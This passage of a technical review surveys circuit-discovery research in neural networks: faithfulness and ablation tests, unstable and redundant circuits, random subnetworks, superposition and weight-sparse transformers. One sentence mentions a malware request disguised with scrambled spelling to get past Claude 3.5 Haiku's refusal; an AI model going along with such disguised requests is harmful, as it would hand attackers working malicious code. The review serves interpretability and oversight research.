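Wu and Barez and Khadka all treat each attention head and each whole MLP layer as a unit. Khadka used reinforcement learning to train a program to prune GPT-2 small on twelve tasks, then tried it on seven new ones, such as choosing "he" for Dave or completing an acronym. After a little further training, the program found circuits of 290 to 700 links out of about 32,000. Their faithfulness was between 0.89 and 0.995 on a demanding score that compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. Before this extra training, the program had found slightly larger circuits. Ablating those from the full model destroyed the behaviour, and random circuits of the same size did not reproduce it.

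In *Seeing Through Circuits*, Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026) found similarly small circuits in vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. To find the circuit for zebras, they cut the zebra out of each photograph and had another model fill the hole with plausible background. They then replaced the activity on one link at a time with its value for the edited photograph, and dropped the link if the score for "zebra" hardly changed. The image classifier ViT-B still labelled its target class almost perfectly with fewer than 10% of its links. The best older method needed about ten times as many links.

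They measured this accuracy only on pictures of the target class, so a circuit biased towards "zebra" for every image would also score well. An intervention gives better evidence. Writing a misleading word on an image can fool CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The researchers found the circuit that carries the word's effect and weakened the signal along it. With large text, the attack's success rate fell from 39.1% to 2.8%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%. The same intervention on random circuits of equal size did not have this effect.

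The average number of links per unit is much lower in these studies than in Llama's neuron circuits. The scores below measure different things, and the averages for larger units include units outside the circuit:

| Study | Units | Links kept | Links per receiving unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khadka, GPT-2 small | Heads and MLP layers | 290–700 of about 32,000 | 2–4 | 0.89–0.995 |
| Wu and Barez, Llama 3.2 1B | Heads and MLP layers | 5,000 of 386,713 | 9 | 0.6 |
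| Żukowska and colleagues, ViT-B | Heads and MLP layers | Under 10% of about 2,000 | Up to 8 | Near-perfect accuracy |
| Arora and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B | Neurons | About 100,000 of up to 500,000 | 100 | Just over 0.8 |

These low numbers provide little evidence about dilution between neurons, because a single link between two MLP layers in GPT-2 small combines 9.4 million pairs of neurons. Similarly, an arrow between two boxes in a fly diagram can stand for hundreds of cells.

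### The background that ablation removes

Average ablation holds the background constant at its usual level rather than at zero. Suppose a neuron fires when its total input is above 51.5. The circuit contributes 3 if the subject is plural and 0 if it is singular, and thousands of other inputs together contribute 50 on average, with a standard deviation of 5. With the other inputs fixed at their average, the total is 53 for a plural subject and 50 for a singular one, so the neuron always responds correctly. If the other inputs vary randomly, it responds wrongly 38% of the time. If they are set to zero, it never fires. Average ablation therefore makes the circuit look more reliable than it is in the intact model, even though the circuit still relies on the average input from the units it leaves out.

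The average values that replace those of the ablated neurons may also help perform the task. Arora and colleagues averaged over sentences built on the same template, which share most of their grammar, so the ablated neurons can still signal that a verb comes next. The remaining 200 neurons decide between "is" and "are", but producing either verb may take many more. The faithfulness score is also a ratio of two averages over all test sentences, so if a circuit overshoots on some sentences and undershoots on others, the errors cancel.

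Wu and Barez, Khadka and Żukowska and colleagues replace activity with its value on an altered prompt, which keeps more of the background's variation. But the altered prompt is nearly identical to the original, so most of the background is what the circuit would normally receive. This test isolates whatever differs between the two prompts. The small circuits for capitals, verbs and misleading text had large effects in steering and completeness tests, which leave the rest of the network running.

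Most of the tasks are short and follow a template, with one right answer and an obvious alternative. Circuits for less structured behaviour could be larger or harder to find, as the MMLU results suggest. Unusual prompts, which an overseer might most want to understand, are even harder to trace. *Circuit Tracing* describes a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku refused a request for malware disguised with scrambled spelling. Almost every unit on the disguised words in the attribution graph was an error term, so the paper could not trace what had triggered the refusal.

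## Whether repeated searches find the same circuit

A search for a small, faithful circuit has an enormous number of candidates. GPT-2 small has 32,491 links between its heads and MLP layers, and the number of ways to pick 1,000 of them has more than 1,900 digits. Some of these subnetworks might give the right answers even if the intact model works differently. Researchers can check for this by repeating the search with new prompts, another method or a penalty for reusing links.

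### Working subnetworks in untrained networks

A search can find an accurate subnetwork even in a network that has learned nothing. In *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019), Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues gave image classifiers random weights and never changed them. Their algorithm scores every weight, keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer, and adjusts the scores by gradient descent. In a Wide ResNet-50 with random weights, it found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 but classified images equally well.

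They explain this with a counting argument. If each subnetwork has a tiny chance q of working, and there are S subnetworks, the chance that none of them works is roughly (1 − q)ˢ. If q is one in a billion and S is ten billion, this is about 0.00005. (The formula treats the subnetworks as independent, although they share weights.)

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) shows mathematically that, for any target network whose weights stay within certain limits, a random network with twice as many layers and enough neurons in each almost certainly contains a subnetwork that closely matches the target on every input. To imitate a weight of 0.3, for example, you search many random two-link paths for one whose weights multiply to about 0.3, then delete the others. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (Otsuka, Chijiwa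 and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to attention heads and to transformers without normalization layers. *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?* (Shen, Yao and colleagues, 2021) found such subnetworks in practice. One of them, with trained word embeddings but otherwise random weights, reached 98% of a small trained transformer's score on a translation benchmark.

These subnetworks don't show how the random network does the task, because the random network can't do it. The subnetworks' ability comes from choosing which weights to keep.

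Circuit searches have less freedom, since they usually keep or drop whole links between components instead of individual weights. Malach and colleagues also proved that deleting whole neurons from a random network with one hidden layer is only about as powerful as training its output weights, which can't efficiently approximate even a single ReLU neuron. A circuit made of whole heads or neurons is therefore less likely to fit by chance than these results might suggest.

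### Random circuits and what remains without the circuit

One standard control compares a circuit with random sets of the same number of links. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models for the task of continuing a repeated sequence of words by copying. Each circuit outperformed all 100 random sets it was compared with. This rules out the possibility that any set of links that size would perform equally well, but a search compares far more than 100 candidates, so it could still find such a circuit by chance. A stricter control would run the same search on an untrained model.

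The complement control tests a circuit's completeness by removing its links from the full model. In the same study, this reduced accuracy to 0% for 69 of the 75 circuits, and to at most one correct answer in 225 for the other six. The intact model therefore depends on these links. An untrained network could not produce this result because it has no performance to lose.

But removing a circuit can also do general damage. Li and Subramani (2026) checked for this in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* by removing circuits for six tasks from five models and measuring the effect on every task. Removing a circuit of heads and MLP layers usually did more harm than removing an equal number of random heads and MLP layers from outside it. However, removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm as removing the task's own, with a difference of 0.7 percentage points for one search method and 5.4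 for another. The circuits also shared many components. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits, and 14 of these were whole MLP layers.

Circuits of individual neurons were much more task-specific. Removing a task's own circuit lowered performance on that task by 27 to 29 points more than removing another task's circuit did. But the neurons varied greatly from prompt to prompt. Neurons that appeared in at least half of a task's single-prompt circuits made up only about 4% of each circuit, compared with 78% to 89% for heads and MLP layers.

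Each single-prompt circuit contained a tenth of the model's neurons, or about 23,000 to 35,000, so 4% of a circuit is roughly 1,000 neurons. That is several times the 200 that were enough for verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. A stable group of that size could still exist among thousands of less important neurons that change with the prompt.

### Two circuits with 4% overlap

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched for different circuits for the same task. They found one for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small, then penalised its links and searched again. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 links. They shared 96, which is 4.1% of all the links in either circuit. Each circuit picked the right name every time with all other links set to zero. Removing either one from the full model reduced accuracy to about 46%, slightly worse than guessing between the two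 names. On other standard tasks, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

Chen and colleagues conclude that a task does not have one special circuit. The circuits they found differed in most of their links but shared a few important ones. In 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 links appeared every time, but each circuit contained about 3% of the model's links, so 20 unrelated circuits would almost certainly have had none in common. With only those 11 links, the model picked the right name over 90% of the time, and with only three of them, it did so 86.7% of the time. When the researchers banned those three links, the search could no longer find a circuit with more than 80% accuracy.

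The researchers argue that even this core is dispensable, because the search no longer needed it once they split the task by the order of the names. But splitting the task makes it much easier. In one group, which has sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, and in the other group it is always the second. A circuit that copies the first name would get every sentence in the first group right.

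The three-link core may also use a shortcut. It runs from the input through the first MLP layer and an attention head to the output. This head is one of the two that make the correct answer less likely in the intact model. The links that direct its attention are set to zero, so it should attend to all words equally. If it lowers the score of every name it attends to, it lowers John's twice and Mary's once, leaving Mary's higher. This is only an inference from the links that remain, but it illustrates how a circuit could give the correct answer without working as the full model does.

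A search can take more shortcuts if its circuit only has to get the answer right. Chen and colleagues tried another method on the same task with two goals. When the circuits had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next word, any two overlapped by at least 34%. When they only had to choose the correct name, the overlap fell as low as 6%.

### Could any test single out one circuit?

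An explanation is identifiable if enough evidence could in principle single it out. Bayat Makou and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Méloux and colleagues that tested whether explanations are identifiable in networks that had learned simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate. Many different circuits made no errors, a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and the number of valid explanations grew sharply with the size of the network.

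Chen and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect the same in large models. Suppose each of 40 links changes the gap between the right and wrong answers' scores by between −1 and 1. The links have about a trillion subsets, and each subset's total lies between −40 and 40. If we divide that range into steps of 0.001, each step contains an average of 14 million subsets, so many different sets of links will give almost the same total. The totals don't need to match exactly, because any gap above zero gives the right answer.

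This argument assumes that the links' effects roughly add up. Like the counting argument for random networks, it shows that many working subsets exist, but not that the intact model relies on them. Chen and colleagues go further and say that their alternative circuits are all active in normal operation, but a circuit's good performance with everything else set to zero is weak evidence for that claim.

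In 2024, Shi and colleagues proposed statistical tests of whether a circuit is sufficient, necessary and free of superfluous parts. Bayat Makou and colleagues note that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Even a circuit that passes may not be the only one that does, so later studies added other requirements. Li and Subramani ask whether the same parts recur across prompts and are specific to the task, while Bayat Makou and colleagues ask whether a circuit found on one kind of input works on another.

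### Testing a circuit on other versions of its task

Rai, Geva and Yao first showed in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) that a highly faithful circuit can contain a mixture of mechanisms. They searched for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using addition problems, questions about which object is in which box, or an equal mixture of both. Each circuit kept 5% of the model's links.

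| Prompts used in the search | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit worked on both tasks, although neither separate circuit worked on the other's task. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's links came from the two separate circuits, so it combined them rather than being a new, general mechanism.

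The researchers then looked for the same problem within a single task. They wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the sentence structure, difficulty or subject matter, and found a circuit for each version in up to three models. For 136 pairs of versions, they tested each circuit on the other version's prompts, again at 5% of links. Both circuits worked on the other version in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

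Rai and colleagues propose sorting the prompts before searching. They estimate how much each link contributes to each answer, group the prompts with similar patterns, and find a separate circuit for each group. The sorting cleanly separated prompts from different tasks. Within tasks, it mostly separated the two versions in the seven pairs where neither version's circuit had worked on the other version. The resulting circuits clearly specialised in different versions in four of these seven pairs, and weakly in a fifth. Circuits from random groups did so in two of the seven. For the other 129 pairs, sorting was not consistently better than splitting the prompts at random, so the method mainly finds large differences.

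### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Bayat Makou and colleagues give reasons to be cautious about treating different circuits as different mechanisms. Their copying task always required the same computation, but they varied how common the words were, using four frequency bands from rare to common and a mixed set. They ran the search three times on fresh prompts for each of the five conditions.

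Repeated searches found considerably different circuits, even within the same frequency band. Circuits from the same band overlapped by an average of 80% in the smallest model and 39% in the largest. Circuits from different bands overlapped almost as much, at 76% and 37%. Yet circuits from repeated searches worked equally well on one another's prompts.

Links that appeared in only one condition do not seem to be specialised for it. About 90% of them turned up in just one of the three repeated searches, and adding them to a core of links found in every condition improved performance on other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition where they were found. Links found in at least three of the five conditions alone recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in all but the smallest model.

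The researchers also replaced a model's internal state on one prompt with its state on another. In the four larger models, the output followed the replacement at least 94% of the time, and whether the two prompts came from the same frequency band made almost no difference. This result is better evidence of a shared mechanism than overlap between circuits is, because it does not depend on the circuit search.

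To confirm that their tests could detect a real difference, they trained small transformers to follow two rules. The first token determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or give a memorised answer. Separate ablations confirmed that six of the models used different components for the two rules. In all six, links specific to one rule did not help with the other. A smaller study of verb agreement in the Pythia models gave results similar to those for copying.

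These findings weaken part of Rai and colleagues' case. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found on rarer words had 92% accuracy on common ones, while circuits found on common words had only 72% on rarer ones. But the internal-state test indicated that the model handled both the same way. The 86 pairs in which only one circuit worked on the other version are therefore weak evidence of separate mechanisms. Rai and colleagues also estimated the noise in their tests by resampling the test prompts, which does not measure how much a circuit might change if they repeated the search.

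The seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other are harder to dismiss. Changing the position of the relevant object or the structure of a sentence may also change the required computation more than replacing common words with rare ones does.

*Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) gives further evidence that one task can involve several mechanisms. Sun compared 64 kinds of addition problem in Gemma-2-2b, defined by the number of digits in each operand, and ranked the model's links by importance for each kind. The rankings fell into about five groups, which depended partly on whether the first or second number was longer. Swapping the two numbers sometimes changed accuracy by more than 20 percentage points, although it doesn't change the answer. The number of groups depends on the similarity threshold, and a looser one puts all 64 kinds together.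 But accuracy also varied with the order of the numbers, which suggests that the differences between rankings are not just search noise.

### When other components take over

A component can be important even if removing it has little effect, because other components may compensate for the loss, which is called self-repair. Suppose one head adds 2 points to the correct answer's score. When a researcher removes it, a second head that was contributing nothing adds 1.5. The score falls by only 0.5, so the first head looks a quarter as important as it was. In GPT-2 small, backup heads take over in this way when researchers remove the name movers. McGrath and colleagues found in 2023 that other components can also compensate for the loss of a whole layer, which they called the hydra effect.

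Redundant parts can all be active at once. Chen and colleagues removed the three core links from the full model in every combination. With any one link removed, the model still chose the right name at least 99.8% of the time, but with any two removed, its accuracy fell to about 31%. Testing the links one at a time would have made all three look unnecessary. Because the three form a single chain, removing one should already break it, so they must also matter through other routes. Removing the copying heads in GPT-2 small together likewise did much more damage than removing them separately.

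A claim that a component is unnecessary therefore holds only while the rest of the model is intact. Li and Subramani found that removing a circuit can damage many behaviours at once, so a claim that a circuit is necessary for one behaviour also requires testing the effect of its removal on others.

Redundancy can also make a search unstable. If either of two links is enough, a method that removes links one at a time can drop whichever it tests first and then has to keep the other. Chen and colleagues saw this kind of instability in ACDC, a widely used method of this type, when they changed only the arbitrary order in which it tested the heads within each layer. The resulting circuits contained 353 links on average, but only 174 links appeared in all of them.

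Changing the search method can have an even larger effect. Li and Subramani found that circuits of heads and MLP layers identified by two methods for the same task overlapped by 23% on average, compared with 56% for circuits identified by one method for two different tasks. Some methods also find much less accurate circuits than others. In Pythia-410m, ACDC's circuits had 96% accuracy on the copying task, while circuits of the same size from EAP-IG, which estimates each link's effect from gradients, had 9% accuracy.

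Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend running at least three searches and keeping the links that appear in most of them. In their study, this raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points. Anatomists similarly trust connections more when they recur across fly brains.

### Three explanations for unstable circuits

Searches could disagree because no small circuit exists, because several do, or because the search is noisy. Each explanation predicts different results:

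| Explanation | Results that would support it |
|---|---|
| No small circuit exists | Even the best searches need a large part of the model, and smaller circuits do no better than random ones |
| Several small circuits exist | Circuits for different prompts fail on one another's prompts in repeated searches, or two circuits for the same prompts can each keep the intact model working when the other is removed |
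| The search is noisy | Repeated searches on similar prompts disagree, but the circuits work on one another's prompts and their common links do most of the work |

The first explanation fits poorly with the results for simple tasks, where small circuits far outperform random ones, but it is harder to rule out for exam questions. Wu and Barez found that EAP-IG's circuits had to include about 26% of the links in Llama-3.2-1B to beat random links on astronomy questions. They attribute this to the search, because their paraphrase method found much smaller circuits that worked.

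Noise explains much of the variation in Bayat Makou and colleagues' copying circuits, while Rai and colleagues' seven pairs and Sun's addition problems suggest that models use different mechanisms for different prompts. There is less evidence that a model has several independent circuits for the same prompt. Removing the first of Chen and colleagues' two circuits left about 93% of the second circuit's links in place, but the model could then do no better than guess. If the circuits were independent, the second should still have been able to do the task. The 96 links they share may be essential to both, or removing so many links may have disrupted the second circuit indirectly. A more direct test would be to find two circuits with no links in common, then remove each one separately and both together.

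## Small circuits hidden by shared neurons, and networks trained to be sparse

The dilution argument and many circuit searches rely on counting neurons and the links between them. The main theoretical reply is that neurons may be the wrong units to count. A network could look dense neuron by neuron and still contain many small circuits that lie along other directions in its activity space, with each neuron taking part in many of them.

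### Features spread across neurons

Suppose a layer of 100 neurons stores 100 features. Each feature is a pattern across all the neurons, with each neuron's activity at either +0.1 or −0.1. With suitable signs, the 100 patterns are at right angles to one another. A unit in the next layer can then read one feature exactly if its weights match that feature's pattern. Each neuron supplies 1% of this unit's total weight, so the unit has 100 effective inputs, even though it depends on only one feature.

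Superposition goes further by storing more features than the layer has dimensions, so the patterns have to overlap. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give an example with three features in two dimensions. The features A, B and C have directions 120° apart:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

A feature's value is the dot product of the layer's activity and the feature's direction, with negative results set to zero, as in a ReLU.

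| Active features | Activity of the two neurons | Totals for A, B, C | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is read perfectly. Two active features interfere, so each is read at half strength. When all three are active, the layer looks the same as when none is. The scheme therefore works only if features are rarely active together.

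The same is true in larger layers. If n features share m dimensions, the squared overlaps between one feature and all the others add up to at least n/m − 1 on average. For 7,680 features in GPT-2 small's 768 dimensions, that minimum is 9. If 1% of the features are active at a time, with independent effects of size 1, their interference has a variance of about 0.09 and a typical size of 0.3, so a signal of 1 stands out. If half of them are active, the typical size is 2.1 and the signal is lost.

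### Fitting many circuits into one network

A network also has to compute with its features, which is harder than storing them. In *Circuits in Superposition*, Bushnaq and Mendel (2024) worked out how one large network could run many small ones that share its neurons. Errors in their original design grew too fast from layer to layer, and *Circuits in Superposition 2* (2025) describes a corrected version.

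The large network has D neurons per layer and must run T small circuits, each d neurons wide. On any given input, z circuits are active. If circuits could not share neurons, the network could hold only D/d of them. To fit more, the design copies each circuit neuron onto several network neurons and reads its value as the average of the copies. Any two circuit neurons share at most one network neuron.

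Sharing neurons creates noise in two steps:

1. An active circuit with a signal of size 1 leaks into the other circuits. The leak into each has a variance of about d/D.
2. In the next layer, the other circuits leak some of this noise back into the active ones, which multiplies its variance by d/D again.

With z active circuits as sources and about T circuits passing the noise back, the variance is zT(d/D)², so

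noise ≈ √(zT) × d/D

Like a single neuron, a circuit works only while its signal is larger than the noise. Circuits that do similar things can cause the same problem as correlated inputs.

The noise also builds up with depth. By layer l, its variance is about l − 1 times as large as in layer 2. For a network 1,000 neurons wide and circuits four neurons wide, the formula gives these values, relative to a signal of 1 (it leaves out constant factors, so they are only a rough guide):

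| Circuits | Active at once | Noise in layer 2 | Noise in layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| 500 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.28 | 0.63 |
| 5,000 | 4 | 0.57 | 1.26 |

These are average errors. To keep every circuit reliable on every input, the limit is stricter. Apart from logarithmic factors, it is

T ≈ D² ÷ (z²d²)

The number of circuits can therefore grow with the number of weights, which is proportional to D², instead of with the number of neurons. In the example, the limit is 62,500 circuits if only one is active at a time, compared with 250 without sharing. The limit falls to 625 with ten active, and with 16 active, sharing neurons no longer raises the limit.

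The design also requires a threshold that keeps inactive circuits from responding to small inputs. Without it, the noise would grow by a factor of about √(Td/D) in every layer, or 4.5 for the 5,000 circuits in the table.

*Rotations in Superposition* tests this theory with weights set by hand. Each circuit had to rotate a two-dimensional vector six times, but only if an "on" signal was present. In a network of the example's size, it was hard to fit even about 500 circuits before errors overwhelmed the computation. According to a comment under the post, the method works when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. This limit allows 250 circuits in the example network, no more than it could hold without sharing neurons, although wider networks should benefit more.

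The square-root formula does not apply to every network, because other designs have different limits. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use error-correcting layers so that a network of width D can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about D^1.5. According to *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Adler and Shavit reached nearly D² by applying a threshold after every stage. *Ping pong computation in superposition* describes a design with no noise, apparently for one active circuit at a time.

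Real models may be far from these limits. *Rotations in Superposition* suggests, as speculation, that GPT-2 might not have many more independent circuits than neurons, because many facts can share one mechanism. For example, a general circuit for sentences that end in "Paris" could complete both "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The capital of France is".

### What could count against the reply?

The reply becomes untestable if its defenders can pick new directions whenever a search fails. A layer has endless directions, and some may give a tidy description by chance. Shi and colleagues cite experiments with sparse autoencoders whose directions barely moved from their random starting values. These autoencoders scored almost as well as fully trained ones on several common tests.

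A learned description of a model can also match the model's behaviour while misrepresenting how it works. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a toy model with a known mechanism. The transcoder represented the model's chain of several steps as a sum of single steps.

Negative results are hard to interpret too, because a linear probe can fail even when the features are present. If one dimension stores two rare features, one as a positive value and the other as a negative value, a linear probe can explain at most half of the variation in each, while a ReLU recovers both almost perfectly.

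But the theory does make testable predictions. Only a few circuits should be active at once, and each should use a small fraction of the network's neurons, because any neuron that lets the signal through also lets noise through. *Circuits in Superposition 2* mentions supporting preliminary experiments in which small trained networks used few neurons per circuit when their inputs were noisy, but not when the inputs were clean. The prediction is tentative, though, and *Compressed Computation* (2025) studies a toy model whose circuits are dense.

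If the prediction is right, an ordinary model should need few neurons for each task, but each of those neurons should also serve many other tasks. In Llama, 200 neurons were enough for verb agreement, which fits the first expectation but would also fit a simpler theory in which neurons are the right units.

Someone who proposes particular directions can also fix them in advance, predict what new interventions will do, and compare the results with those for random directions. Shi and colleagues sort claims about features into six levels, the highest of which requires correct predictions about changes that the explanation was not fitted to.

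### Training a network with few links

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained transformers whose neurons have few connections, so they did not have to search for hidden directions. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually reduced the number they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained.

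The models learned to predict Python code. Gao and colleagues then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained a mask to keep as few units as possible while reaching a target accuracy, and fixed the other units at their average activity. The links in the circuit are the nonzero weights between the kept units.

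In a comparison of sparse and dense models that predicted code equally well overall, the sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller. Removing these circuits from the intact sparse models severely damaged performance on the tasks, so the models depended on the circuits.

The circuit for closing strings has only 12 units and nine links:

1. In the first MLP layer, one neuron detects an opening quotation mark of either kind. Another neuron is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
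2. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the other neuron's value to the current position, which raises the score of the matching closing mark.

The two neurons and the head's two channels have 41 links to the rest of the network, including the nine in the circuit. Gao and colleagues therefore hope researchers could trace such a circuit from the weights without choosing a task first.

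A circuit that counts brackets is less isolated, with 283 links between its six channels and the rest of the network. It estimates how deeply nested a list is by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers correctly predicted that a long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list with one bracket instead of two. A correct prediction about new inputs is stronger evidence for a mechanism than the size of a circuit.

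At a fixed total size, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but predicted code less well. Larger models improved on both counts, but sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had difficulty going beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits interpretable, and they don't expect models of this kind to match the most capable models.

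### Does the sparse model really work this way?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a strict test with two requirements. If an explanation treats two values of a unit as equivalent, swapping them should not affect performance. If it treats a unit as irrelevant, replacing the unit's value with any other value it takes on ordinary text should not affect performance either.

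The circuits met the first requirement on only some tasks. In early tests, the second requirement was much harder to meet than the average-ablation test. Average ablation removes the background variation that Worden worries about. Gao and colleagues argue that it is still good enough for their purposes, partly because removing the circuits does so much damage.

*Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) gives stronger reasons for doubt, using similar models trained on short stories. The sparse models again had smaller circuits on two tasks, though on a third only some of them did. But the search also found a circuit that was over 95% accurate at a nonsense task the model had never learned, continuing with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. That circuit had about 30 units, compared with about 10 for choosing "he" or "she" correctly.

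Even circuits for real tasks could work differently from the intact model. In one circuit, an attention head attended equally to every word, although in the intact model it attended to the name. Another task was to choose the pronoun for the first of two people of different genders. When both people had the same gender instead, the intact model still gave the correct pronoun an average probability of 81%. Many of the circuits gave it almost none, probably because they had learned to choose the opposite of the second person's gender.

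Drori ablated units by setting them to zero because this gave smaller circuits, but says that setting them to their averages might have been more faithful. These results are therefore evidence against the method of finding circuits rather than against sparse training. The 16-fold difference also remains uncertain until someone repeats the comparison with a stricter search.

### Single weights with a recognisable job

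In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed one weight at a time, without choosing a task, and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight matters, such as "the current word is *import* or *from*".

To test a rule, they restored the weight only where the rule applied, and then only where it did not. A good rule had to recover at least 75% of the weight's effect in the first case and no more than 25% in the second. It also had to keep working on new text and apply to no more than half of all positions.

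| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 0.4% |

Drori's sparse and dense models are the fairest comparison, because they have the same architecture and training text. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights with large effects had reliable rules, while the dense models had few or no weights with effects that large. We would expect this if dense models spread their computation over many weights.

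Most nonzero weights in the sparse models still had no reliable rule for when they mattered. The rules could describe only nearby words, so this result may underestimate how many weights have a clear function. The rules also don't explain what a weight computes.

### Eleven neurons to predict "eat"

In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) made a different kind of sparse model. Its weights are dense, but at most eight of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer can be active at a time. Leo Gao explains in *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* that rarely active units may still have many connections, while zeroing weights reduces the number of connections.

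The model has five layers and was trained on simple children's stories. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with 98% probability. A circuit of 11 neurons kept 95% of that probability when all other MLP neurons were set to zero (a faithfulness of 0.95). Removing those 11 neurons from the full model left 20% of the original probability (a completeness of 0.2), while removing 11 random neurons had almost no effect. The circuit includes neurons that respond to the last few words, neurons related to hunger, and neurons that favour verbs or "eat" itself.

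At most 40 of the model's 40,960 MLP neurons can be active at any one word, so eleven is a much larger share of the active neurons than of the total. The attention heads also keep running, and the search tested the neurons on the same sentence it used to choose them.

For 14 of 15 other prompts, a circuit of at most 50 neurons reached a faithfulness of 0.95. Including the first prompt, the median size of the successful circuits was 12 neurons. Completeness was less consistent. Three neurons were enough to predict "mirror" after "She brushed her hair and looked in the", but removing them left 90% of the word's probability, so the model had other ways to predict it. With 20 neurons per circuit, 11 of the 16 circuits had a completeness of 0.2 or lower.

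### From sparse models to ordinary ones

Sparse training shows that small circuits can do these tasks, but ordinary dense models might do them differently, because forcing a network to use few links or few active neurons favours solutions that need few. When Gao and colleagues applied the same search to dense models, they found much larger circuits. The size difference alone doesn't show whether the dense models use equally small circuits in other directions, hidden by superposition, or a mechanism that is spread out in every direction.

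Korznikov and colleagues show how a dense layer could hide a sparse one. They trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of their sparse layers, which has just eight neurons active at a time. The dense layer reproduced 92% of the variation in the output. Based on which neurons were active together, each sparse neuron corresponded mainly to about 20 dense ones, and each dense neuron corresponded to about 150 sparse ones, which often had unrelated roles. Someone who saw only the dense layer would therefore find neurons that respond to many things, even though the layer it imitates is sparse.

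In this case, however, the researchers knew that a sparse original existed, and recovering it was still hard. They trained a transcoder on the original sparse layer with the correct number of features and active units, and its output directions matched those of the real neurons with an average cosine of only 0.71. A sparse autoencoder reached 0.46. For an ordinary language model, nobody knows whether a sparse original exists.

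Gao and colleagues tried to link the two kinds of model more directly. They trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" at each layer that translate one model's activity into the other's. The training rewarded accurate translations and required mixtures of sparse and dense layers to match the dense model's predictions. They then changed one channel in the sparse model from its value for a double quotation mark to its value for a single one, and translated the change into the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar test on whether a line of code should end in a colon had a weaker effect.

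These tests, which Gao and colleagues call preliminary, show that the bridge found directions that influence the dense model's answer, but not that the dense model computes the answer with the same few links. Many mechanisms could use a direction that represents the type of quotation mark, and the training had already pushed the two models' activity to match.

The long lists that caused errors in the sparse model's bracket-counting circuit also caused errors in dense models of similar ability. The dense models may therefore average over the text in the same way, but they could do that with a few units or with thousands. To find out which, researchers could translate the whole sparse circuit into the dense model, remove it there, and check whether bracket counting fails while other abilities remain intact.
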